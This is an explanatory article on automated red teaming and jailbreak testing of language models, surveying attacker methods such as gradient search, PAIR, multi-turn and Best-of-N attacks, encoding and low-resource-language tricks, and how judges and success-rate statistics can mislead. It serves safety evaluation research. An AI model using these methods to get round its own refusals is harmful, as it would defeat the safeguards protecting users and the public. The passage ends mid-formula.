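# Automated red teaming and jailbreak testing across long inputs, images, languages and replayed conversations

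## What is automated red teaming, and why vary the form of the input?

Automated red teaming uses computer programs to search for inputs that make an AI model produce what it should refuse. The programs are often language models themselves, systems like ChatGPT that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a message. Developers train such models to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud and similar harms, and red teaming tests whether that training holds when someone tries to get around it. The term comes from military war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy to expose flaws in a plan. The practice then spread to computer security and later to AI, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026).

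People still do much of this work by hand. In *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI said it built an automated attacker because exercises with human testers take a long time to design and run and yield too few examples to retrain a model on.

A request can reach a model as a short typed question, at the end of a very long document, as a picture or recording, in another language, or partway through a conversation that someone else began. A model that refuses a request in one form may not refuse it in another, so testers vary the form.

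### One request through the test loop

Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer has trained a chatbot never to explain how to fold a paper boat. The question "How do I fold a paper boat?" is the base request. The chatbot is the target model, and it refuses the request when asked plainly. The attacker, which may be a person, a program or another model, then changes the request, perhaps by setting it inside a story or translating it. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or a model, reads the target model's response to the new version and decides whether it explains how to fold the boat. If it does, the judge records a success, and the attacker's change counts as a jailbreak, which is a change to the input or its context that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

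Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put this in symbols in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research. If $P$ is the base request, $T$ the attacker's change and $M$ the target model, the response is $R = M(T(P))$, and the attack succeeds when $\mathrm{Judge}(R, P)$ is true. The judge compares the response with the base request rather than the attacker's version, because the attacker may have changed the wording beyond recognition. A reply that continues the story but never gets to the folding therefore counts as a failed attack.

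Testers repeat the loop over many base requests. If the judge records a success for 30 out of 200, the attack success rate (ASR) is 15%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate counts goals reached, and each goal may have taken many attacks. An attacker that tries fifty versions of the boat question and succeeds with one may score a full success on that request, so an ASR means little without the number of attempts per request.

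### The main kinds of attacker

The simplest source of attacks is a fixed list of prompts, such as AdvBench, a set of about 500 from 2023. Every model receives the same inputs, which makes results easier to compare, but *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a red-team system should also discover new failures, and a fixed list cannot do that. Lists also become less useful over time. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety training can raise scores on public benchmarks to their maximum while other weaknesses remain. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that most of the lists are also in English.

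Gradient-guided search needs white-box access, meaning access to the inside of the model. Gradients show how a small change in the input would raise or lower the probability of a given output. The attacker chooses the opening of a compliant answer as the target output, adds a string of arbitrary word fragments to the base request, and repeatedly uses the gradients to decide which fragment to swap next. The finished string often looks like gibberish. The best-known version of this method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). In *GPT-Red*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's announcement, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) note that such methods often require white-box access and a great many queries, and that their results carry over poorly to new models. An outsider testing a commercial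 model can only build the string on an open model and hope it transfers.

A language model that rewrites prompts needs no such access. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model receives the goal, writes a version of the request, reads the target model's response and revises. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, reports that PAIR typically needs fewer than twenty queries, while GCG needs more than 250 times as many. Padmakumar and colleagues later trained the attacker, a small open model, with a small reward for writing a well-formed attack and a large one for an attack that worked. It improved even on goals absent from its training. In *AutoRISE* (2026), Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri had a coding agent rewrite the attack program itself, which raised the average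 attack success rate by 17 points over the strongest rival method.

A multi-turn attacker spreads the request over a conversation. It might open with the history of paper folding, move on to toy boats, and ask for the steps only once the subject is well established. It is usually adaptive, meaning it chooses its next input after seeing the target's last response. In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran many kinds of attack against 20 models and found that adaptive, multi-turn and multi-agent methods were far more successful than fixed templates. Some succeeded more than 90% of the time even against advanced models, while fixed templates often succeeded less than 20% of the time against the most robust ones. Results from adaptive attacks are harder to compare across models, because the attacker's second message depends on the target's first reply and so no two models receive quite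 the same test.

### From 2022 to the frameworks of 2026

The fully automatic loop goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), by Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind. They had one language model write half a million conversational questions, sent these to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and scored the replies with a classifier for offensive language. The chatbot gave 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns reward for outputs that score well. The rate rose above 40%, but the questions became repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible". Lack of variety is still a problem. According to *AutoPI* (2026), RL-Hammer's developers reported that trained attackers like theirs tend to game the measures of variety that researchers add to the reward.

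Human testing continued alongside automated testing. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, published the same year, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 attacks from a human red-teaming effort at Anthropic. People and programs find different things. In Perez and colleagues' comparison, 36% of the human-written questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the untrained attacker, which drew bad replies mostly with innocent-looking questions.

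By early 2024 attack methods had multiplied, and their inventors were testing them in incompatible ways. *HarmBench* (2024) was an early attempt at a shared benchmark, with 18 attack methods and 33 models. Those models are now outdated, but newer frameworks still package many attackers with common judges and targets. *OpenRT* does this with 37 attack methods, for text and images, in single messages and whole conversations. Wang and colleagues compare it with nine earlier frameworks. By their account, eight handled only text, and the ninth, built for images, handled only single exchanges. Some newer forms of input still have little coverage. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a system with over 45 attack algorithms and 450 ways of transforming a prompt, including changes of language, but only one of the algorithms combines vision, audio and text. *FERRET* (Mehrabi,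 Albiero and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker built at Meta that mixes text and images within one conversation.

GPT-Red shows how strong a trained attacker has become. OpenAI trained it by self-play, rewarding it for breaking a population of defending models while those models learned to resist. In a replica of a public prompt injection contest, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads while doing a task for its user. The result is weak evidence of how well GPT-Red would do at a different aim, getting a model to answer a forbidden question directly.

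### Why the form of the input might matter

Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the models tested in *OpenRT*, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.5% under one attack and 90.5% under another. A tester who had run only the first would have called it very safe. Knowing where refusals fail would help testers decide what else to try, and the usual starting point is *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). *Jailbroken* begins with how developers build a chatbot. They train the model on an enormous body of text, then train it to follow instructions, and also give it much narrower safety training, in which it learns to refuse.

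Their first explanation is competing objectives. Training pushes the model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set the first two against the third. One of their attacks told the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase that a refusal would not naturally follow. With this attack, GPT-4 complied with 22% of 32 base requests. The figure fell to 6% when the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, so the attack's success depended largely on the wording of the phrase.

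The second is what they call mismatched generalization: safety training covers a narrower range of situations than general training, so the model can do things in settings where it never learned to refuse. Their clearest example used Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the plain requests and with 34% when request and answer were both in Base64. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3% of the encoded requests, and 91% of its responses were unclear, mostly because it could not read Base64. GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable to this attack. Wei and colleagues also count translation into other languages and long runs of unrelated requests as ways to exploit mismatched generalization.

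These results come from models from 2023, and the explanations were partly conjecture because the researchers could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their systems. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and the causes insufficiently understood. A security firm's test fits the idea of narrow coverage. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) raised the attack success rate on an open OpenAI model from 14.3% to 71.4% by combining known techniques, though they used only 70 prompts.

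The explanations are useful because they predict different results when a tester changes the form of a request but not its content. For example, if safety training used mostly short exchanges, narrow coverage predicts that refusals weaken as the input grows, even when the extra text is harmless padding. Competing objectives predicts little effect from padding, but weaker refusals when the extra text sets a pattern for the model to continue, such as page after page of questions that all receive obliging answers. Comparing the two kinds of filler at equal length would help to separate the causes.

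If narrow coverage in safety training is the cause, a model may refuse a typed request but answer a picture of the same words, as long as it can read them, and the gap should shrink once developers add pictures to safety training. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of jailbreaks on models that accept images, applies both of Wei and colleagues' explanations to such models. Using a picture does not by itself create a conflict of objectives, but an instruction to complete or describe what the picture shows might. The same reasoning applies to speech.

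If jailbreaks come from gaps in what safety training covered, a model should be weakest in languages that it understands well enough to give a useful answer but that safety training hardly touched. These should fall between the most and least common languages in its training data. In a language with very little training text, the model may fail to understand the request, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with Base64, and give a garbled reply that is no use to an attacker. Competing objectives gives no reason to expect one language to differ from another, since the goals of helping and refusing conflict in all of them.

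Wei and colleagues did not let their attackers alter the message history, so applying their theory to supplied conversation histories extends it beyond its original setting. Competing objectives still strongly predicts that a model will continue to comply if the history shows it already complying. Perez and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2022, when offensive replies early in a dialogue tended to lead to more of them. Narrow coverage predicts the same result if safety training seldom includes conversations that have already gone wrong. A high success rate with supplied histories therefore cannot show which explanation is right.

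### Finding a failure and estimating how often failures occur

One reproduced success with the paper boat proves that an attacker can get the instructions out of this target model. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". It needs no statistics, but it doesn't show how often the model would fail. Much red teaming was never meant to measure that rate. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of the practice, concluded that red teaming does not seem to be planned as a comprehensive measure of risky behaviour.

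A harm rate needs a defined population of requests, a fixed procedure and a judge whose errors the tester knows. Even then, it depends on more than the model. Perez and colleagues got rates of 3.7% and over 40% from the same chatbot by changing the attacker. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the general point that the observed harm rate can change while the model stays the same, if testers change how they attack, judge or sample, or who they assume the adversary is.

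Results that show no failures need the same care. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. If a model fails on a share $p$ of independent prompts, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a model that fails one time in a hundred would show no failures only about 0.5% of the time, so seeing none is good evidence against a failure rate that high. But if the model fails one time in a thousand, the test would find no failures 59% of the time.

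Kaur frames this as a choice between two hypotheses, that the model fails at a given rate or at half that rate. If 520 prompts produce no failures, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14 when the higher rate is 1%, but by only 1.3 when it is 0.1%. A better attacker can increase these factors, but only if it succeeds more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. If an attacker would succeed 90% of the time against either kind, Kaur's formula gives a failed attack zero evidential weight.

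## How does a tester decide that an attack succeeded?

Suppose a tester collects four replies to a disguised request for paper-boat instructions. One is a refusal and another gives folds that work, and any judge should classify both correctly. The third only translates the request into English, and the fourth confidently gives step-by-step folds that don't make a boat. Whether the last two count as successful attacks depends on how the tester defines success.

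Researchers disagree about whether an attack succeeded if the model gives harmful instructions that wouldn't work. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judges' errors, human labellers graded the target model's intent and compliance, so harmful instructions counted as harmful even if they would fail in practice. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) instead requires a response to be relevant, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use. Both definitions are reasonable. The first suits a developer checking whether safety training held, since any compliance matters, and the second suits someone estimating the danger to the public. The same set of responses can have very different attack success rates under the two definitions.

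### From keyword lists to evidence extraction

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry". Any response that contains none of them counts as a success. This method is fast and gives the same verdict every time, but it doesn't check whether the response addresses the request, so the translated question would count as a success. It also misses responses that apologize and then comply.

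A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to tell successful attacks from failed ones. The HarmBench classifier, a version of Meta's Llama 2 13B, reads a description of a harmful behaviour and a response, and decides whether the response is an instance of that behaviour. Classifiers can misjudge responses unlike the ones they learned from, which new attacks and new target models both produce. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers ran five attacks on four open models and had people label 6,642 of the responses. They then tested four trained classifiers, including HarmBench's, on 2,746 of these, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would score 50%. They concluded that the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing on average.

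That result comes from hard cases, because people labelled only responses that another classifier had already flagged as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The classifier that did the flagging still performed poorly, since people found only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses they labelled (22%) harmful.

Many testers now give a general-purpose language model the base request, the response and a written scoring rubric, and have it judge whether the attack succeeded. Rubrics differ considerably. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, uses a single overall verdict. JailbreakRadar, another benchmark, requires the response to add something beyond repeating the prompt, give or offer some of the requested information, and stay relevant to the original question. An incomplete or fictional answer can meet all three conditions.

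A jailbreak often leaves clutter in the response, such as a story or a block of code, which can mislead a model that reads the whole response at once. Some newer judges therefore extract the relevant evidence first. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes one, JADES, which splits the request into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences relevant to each, scores them and combines the scores. For the boat, the sub-questions might cover the paper, the order of the folds and the final shaping.

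*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits up the response rather than the request. One model divides the response into chunks, and another selects those that bear on the request. Two more score the selection for relevance, $s_{rel}$, and conciseness, $s_{con}$, and send comments back to the model that made it. The selection's overall score is $s_{rel} - \beta(1 - s_{con})$, where $\beta$ sets the penalty for including clutter. The loop ends when this score stops rising or after a set number of rounds, and a final model judges only the selected chunks. This takes about ten model calls and 54 seconds per response, so Huang and colleagues also trained a small model to imitate the process in one call.

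Researchers check all of these judges against people, who are slow and expensive and don't always agree. For JailbreakQR, a set of 400 responses, three annotators labelled each response as failed, partly successful or successful, and the majority decided. Their agreement was 0.823 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Three annotators for *JailMeter* reached 0.86 on a similar measure, Fleiss' kappa, over a sample of 100 responses. So when a judge disagrees with the human labels, people would sometimes disagree about the same response too.

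### The StrongREJECT score

The rubric that other studies most often test against is StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed because so many papers counted any response without a refusal as a success. A language model reads the request and the response and gives three ratings. The first, $r$, is 1 if the response is a refusal and 0 if it is not. The others, $s$ and $c$, rate how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

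$$\text{score} = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}.$$

If the model refuses, the first factor is zero, so the whole score is zero. Otherwise, $s + c$ lies between 2 and 10, and subtracting 2 and dividing by 8 rescales it to between 0 and 1.

Say the target model names the right paper and describes most of the folds, but muddles the ending. The judge might give it $r = 0$, $s = 4$ and $c = 3$, for a score of $5/8$, or 0.625. A tester who needs a yes-or-no verdict adds a cutoff. If success means scoring above 0.5, this response succeeds, but with $s = 3$ it would have scored exactly 0.5 and failed. The translated question should score zero, because under the rubric a response with no specific, helpful information counts as a refusal.

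To test the rubric, Souly and colleagues collected four models' responses to 17 jailbreaks and paid five people to rate them. They took the median rating for each of the 1,361 responses and converted it to the rubric's 0-to-1 scale. On average, keyword matching gave scores 0.484 higher than the human ones, while the rubric's were 0.012 higher. When the jailbreaks used on GPT-3.5 Turbo were ranked by score, the correlation between the keyword and human rankings was -0.39, so jailbreaks that scored higher on keyword matching tended to be those that people rated lower. The correlation between the rubric and human rankings was 0.85.

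This is partly because jailbreaks can make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so that any change in its answers would reflect ability. The jailbreaks that were best at suppressing refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. GPT-4o showed the same pattern on harmless exam questions. A keyword judge checks only for refusals, so it gives these worse answers full credit.

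A convincing response can still be wrong. Wu and colleagues collected 154 responses from models that had chosen to give a deliberately false answer to a harmful request instead of refusing. The StrongREJECT rubric marked 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks, and JADES marked 79.2%. Their own judge, which looks up each step on the web and checks the order of the steps, still marked 42.2%. Wu and colleagues didn't verify that each answer was false, so some of those verdicts may be right.

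They also took 137 how-to guides from wikiHow and rearranged the steps so that at least one came before something it depended on. This changed only 1.5% of the StrongREJECT judge's positive verdicts, so that judge would probably accept instructions that can't be followed in the order given. A plain language-model judge changed 71.9% of its positive verdicts, but it also changed 26.6% when the new order still worked, so some of the changes were due to inconsistency rather than the broken order.

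### How judge errors change the success rate

Once a tester has settled on a definition, a judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly marks as successes. Let $a$ be the true success rate. Among all responses, a share $a$ are real successes, and the judge marks $\text{TPR} \times a$ of the total correctly. The remaining $1 - a$ are failures, and the judge adds $\text{FPR} \times (1 - a)$ of the total by mistake. With one response per request, the rate that the tester should expect to see is

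$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1 - a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe models can appear different. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on both models, so $a = 0.5$, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's responses. On model A, the judge's TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16, so the expected ASR is $0.38 + 0.08 = 46\%$. On model B, the rates are 0.90 and 0.30, so the expected ASR is $0.45 + 0.15 = 60\%$. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors, and reporting the judge's accuracy would not reveal it because accuracy is 80% for both models.

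Judges err more on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake on other models. Equal error rates are therefore one condition for comparing two models' attack success rates (ASRs).

False positives matter most when the target model is fairly safe. Take a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, and a model for which $a$ is 0.01. The expected ASR is $0.009 + 0.0495$, or just under 6%, and more than four in five of the recorded successes are mistakes. A tester who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate,

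$$a = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}},$$

but only if those rates hold for the responses in this particular test. Rates from some earlier validation set may not, as the trained judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* showed.

### Eight attacks under three judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of judge affects results. They ran eight attacks on three open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 requests from AdvBench. The three judges were a list of refusal phrases, a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and a larger model, Qwen3-30B, using the StrongREJECT rubric with a cutoff of 0.5. The rates below are averages over the three target models.

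| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Examples of compliance placed before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
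| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training. The attack translated each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, and translated the responses back into English. It was the most successful of the eight attacks according to the keywords and the classifier, and the least successful according to the rubric. In 150 cases (50 requests on each of three models), keyword matching found 144 successes, the classifier 94 and the rubric judge 4.

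Nguyen and colleagues then read the 50 Vicuna responses that had gone to the classifier. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, apparently treating translation as the task. Those responses contain neither a refusal nor help, which explains much of the gap for that model.

The judges can't be ranked consistently from lenient to strict. The classifier counted no successes for the nested-fiction attack, while the rubric judge counted 56 out of 150. For the attack that places examples before the request, the rubric judge counted slightly more successes than the keyword check did, so it must have counted some responses that contained a refusal phrase as successes.

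Success rates also depended on how many attempts each attack had. On Vicuna, under the rubric judge, rewriting had a success rate of 64% and nested fiction 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues gave nested fiction five responses per request instead of one, and cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, nested fiction's rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%.

In another experiment, the researchers sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, unchanged and with no attack. For the classifier and the rubric, a separate scoring model picked one of the 100 responses, and the request counted as a success if the judge accepted that response. For the keywords, a request counted if any response passed. With a single response per request, the success rate on this model had been 0% by all three judges. With 100, it was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the rubric. One of the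 researchers checked the responses by hand, without fixed criteria, and put the rate at roughly 42%. So some of the increase is probably real, and a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly accepts 1% of failed responses, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false success in 50 failed attempts is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39.5%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that Best-of-N, an attack that samples many responses, benefits disproportionately from such errors.

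The study is small, and two of its three target models date from 2023. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels, so they can show that the judges disagree but not how often each is wrong. They also hadn't validated the rubric judge, a Qwen model that had helped to write the persuasion attacks and guide PAIR. The judges didn't always score the same text. When an attack produced several responses, the keyword judge counted a success if any of them lacked a refusal phrase, the classifier scored one that another model had chosen, and the rubric judge kept the highest score it gave. These differences could explain part of the gap between 96.0% and 2.7%, though the results on translated requests suggest that most of it comes from how each judge defines success.

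### Why studies disagree about StrongREJECT

Testers can compare judges with human labels to decide which one to use, but two such comparisons from 2026 reached different conclusions about StrongREJECT using the same set of responses. Huang and colleagues built the set, JailMeter-Eva, by sending disguised versions of 60 harmful questions to GPT-4o mini, discarding the refusals and labelling 330 of the remaining responses. A response counted as a success only if it answered the question completely, and 73 did. Accuracy alone means little on this set, because a judge that marked every attack as a failure would be 78% accurate.

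JailMeter agreed with the human labels on 97.3% of the responses. Its final judging step without extraction reached 87.9%, so there is good evidence that removing the clutter helped. StrongREJECT reached 80.9%, hardly better than labeling every attack a failure, and found only 25.7% of the real successes. JailbreakRadar found 98.6% of the real successes, but only 23.6% of the responses it accepted were successes. These figures imply that if the human labels give an ASR of 22%, JailbreakRadar would report about 92% and StrongREJECT about 8% on the same responses.

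Mu tested six judges: the HarmBench classifier, JailbreakBench, JailbreakRadar, StrongREJECT, JADES and JailMeter. On JailMeter-Eva, a test set built by JailMeter's developers, JADES came first with 95.2% accuracy and a false positive rate of 3.9%. StrongREJECT came second with 93.0% accuracy and the HarmBench classifier came third, so JailMeter ranked no higher than fourth.

Mu also used JailbreakQR, whose 400 responses come from four models and five attacks and include refusals. Partly successful responses counted as successes. JADES again came first with 92.3%, followed by StrongREJECT with 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier with 88.3%. The developers of JADES also created JailbreakQR and may have built the same idea of success into both, which could have given JADES an advantage, so its lead on JailMeter-Eva is better evidence.

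The results most likely clash because different language models applied the rubric. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for StrongREJECT. Mu used a version of Qwen without safety restrictions for every judge that needed a general-purpose model, so that differences between those judges would come from their methods. When Huang and colleagues tried StrongREJECT with the more capable GPT-5.1, it identified none of the real successes. They attribute this to a stronger model applying an already strict rubric more strictly. Alternatively, safety training may make a model less likely to rate harmful text as convincing, and Mu chose an unrestricted model partly to avoid refusals by the judge. Neither comparison shows which explanation is right.

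JailMeter is just as sensitive to the choice of model. It found 94.5% of the real successes with GPT-4o mini but only 6.9% with a small Qwen model. A judge's accuracy depends on both the method and the model, so a tester who switches to a newer model has to check the judge against human labels again.

StrongREJECT therefore looks far too strict in Huang and colleagues' test and far too lenient in Wu and colleagues', but the findings are compatible. Huang and colleagues tested whether responses were complete, and their judge model rejected many that were. Wu and colleagues used another judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, and tested whether convincing answers were true, which the rubric doesn't check. The low share of harmful responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety* applies to another version, a small classifier trained to imitate the rubric's scores, and to responses from attacks that sometimes sampled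 thousands of times. The name "StrongREJECT" alone doesn't identify the version, the model that applied it or the cutoff.

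## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Suppose two teams attack the same chatbot and use the same judge. One reports an attack success rate of 65% and the other 40%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons like this often don't support the conclusion that the attack with the higher rate is better.

They compare the problem to a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe only the patients in the trial. To call the new treatment better, researchers have to infer what would happen in a wider population and argue that three-year survival is a good measure of "better", given side effects and cost. If the trial had counted survivors after two years on the new treatment but after three on the old one, the comparison would be invalid, however many patients took part.

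An ASR also estimates a quantity beyond the test itself. That quantity depends on what counts as a success, which population of requests the tester has in mind, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access, the model's settings and the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. A two-year survival rate and a three-year survival rate, for example, fail this requirement. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR measures its quantity accurately. The requests have to represent the intended population, and the judge has to apply the intended definition of success without making errors that favour one model or attack.

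Two attack success rates (ASRs) can share a name but measure different quantities, so it is easy to compare them by mistake. Suppose a tester has three prompt templates and four requests. Template A works on the first two requests, B only on the third and C only on the fourth. The ASR is 100% if a request counts as broken when any template works, but 50% if the tester reports the best single template. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using "Top-1" for both calculations, and often couldn't tell from a paper or its code which one the researchers had used.

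### One attempt or hundreds

The number of attempts causes the largest discrepancies. If each attempt on a given request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the probability of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

One-shot ASR gives each request a single response, while best-of-$K$ ASR counts a request as broken if any of $K$ responses succeeds, so the two are different quantities. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one attempt, about 60% with 90 attempts and 98% with 392, even though the model is equally safe in all three cases.

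Chouldechova and colleagues' main example comes from *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023). That paper introduced Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words and leaves the request unchanged. On Llama 2 13B, it had an ASR of 0.89, against 0.31 for GCG, the gradient-guided search. The paper concluded that its method was more effective. But Generation Exploitation drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, the researchers ran 500 steps of the search and judged one response to the final prompt.

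If every request had the same chance of success, a success rate of 0.56% per response would reach 0.89 in 392 attempts. So the two figures don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have judged responses to 392 of the 500 prompts that GCG produced as it ran.

They also tested whether the settings themselves mattered, using 100 requests and two Llama 2 models. One-shot ASR stayed at around 20% under most settings, but best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero on others, and even a small chance of success adds up over 49 attempts. As an extreme example, if a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do, both one-shot and best-of-49 ASR are 20%. If every request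 succeeds a fifth of the time, one-shot ASR is still 20%, but best-of-49 ASR is over 99.99%.

Some of a jailbreak's measured success may come from repeated attempts alone. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024) gave each of 17 attacks about 50 attempts per request, but gave the baseline, the unaltered request, one attempt. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts too, on Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 2.0, its success rate reached 0.83. In the original study, the best attack reached 0.88 and most of the others were below 0.6.

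The 0.83 and the 0.88 still can't be compared directly because they come from different judges, so they don't establish that the best attack was only five points better. Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most responses but didn't check. But their result is good evidence that plain repetition is a strong baseline, and they recommend that anyone proposing an attack with a best-of-$K$ score show that it beats $K$ plain repeats.

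The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending that prompt 100 times amounts to one attempt. To check for this, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. A value near 1 means that nearly all the responses were different.

Adaptive attackers also break the assumption, because each message depends on the last reply. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred such messages has run one trial, and that a second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed. Counting each message as a trial would overstate the sample size a hundredfold.

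A published rate may also count prompts rather than responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%) had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which would be a better measure of what users would see.

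### Requests that a model should answer

In the study of 17 attacks, the unaltered requests already succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B and 52% on Vicuna 7B. In some categories the rate was between 80% and 94%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests and found that many weren't harmful, which is a simpler explanation for the high rates than the models being very unsafe. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how the subscription model of adult websites works.

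They compared each of the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy it was supposed to violate. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two clearly acceptable requests. Many asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, such as generate campaign materials for particular groups, but gave no campaign details. Llama 3 answered one of these by saying that it could help and asking for more information. A model that refused only the clear violation and answered the other nine requests would have an attack success rate of 90% in this category. The original study reported rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated them as a sign that the models were failing to enforce OpenAI's rules.

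Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own resampling test on the same 160 requests. Some of the 0.83 must come from answers that no one should object to, which is another reason not to read that figure as a rate of harm.

Even when every request is harmful, comparing categories can also mislead because one category may contain much easier requests than another. A gap between the success rates would then reflect that difference in difficulty. The comparison makes sense if the requests in each category are a fair sample of what real users ask, because the rates then show how often the model complies in practice.

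### Best-of-N and the power law

Some testers use repetition as the attack. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes to a request, such as altering its capitalization, and sent new versions until one worked or they had sent $N$ of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of 159 HarmBench requests when they sent each one once, unchanged. It complied with 41% when they sent up to 100 altered versions of each, and 78% with up to 10,000. They checked by hand every response that an automatic judge flagged.

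At 500 attempts, randomly altered requests succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as repeated, unaltered ones on three leading models of 2024. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore suggest Best-of-N as a tougher baseline than simple resampling.

Since 10,000 attempts per request are expensive, Hughes and colleagues looked for a way to predict the result from fewer. They found that the success rate roughly followed

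$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aK^{-b},$$

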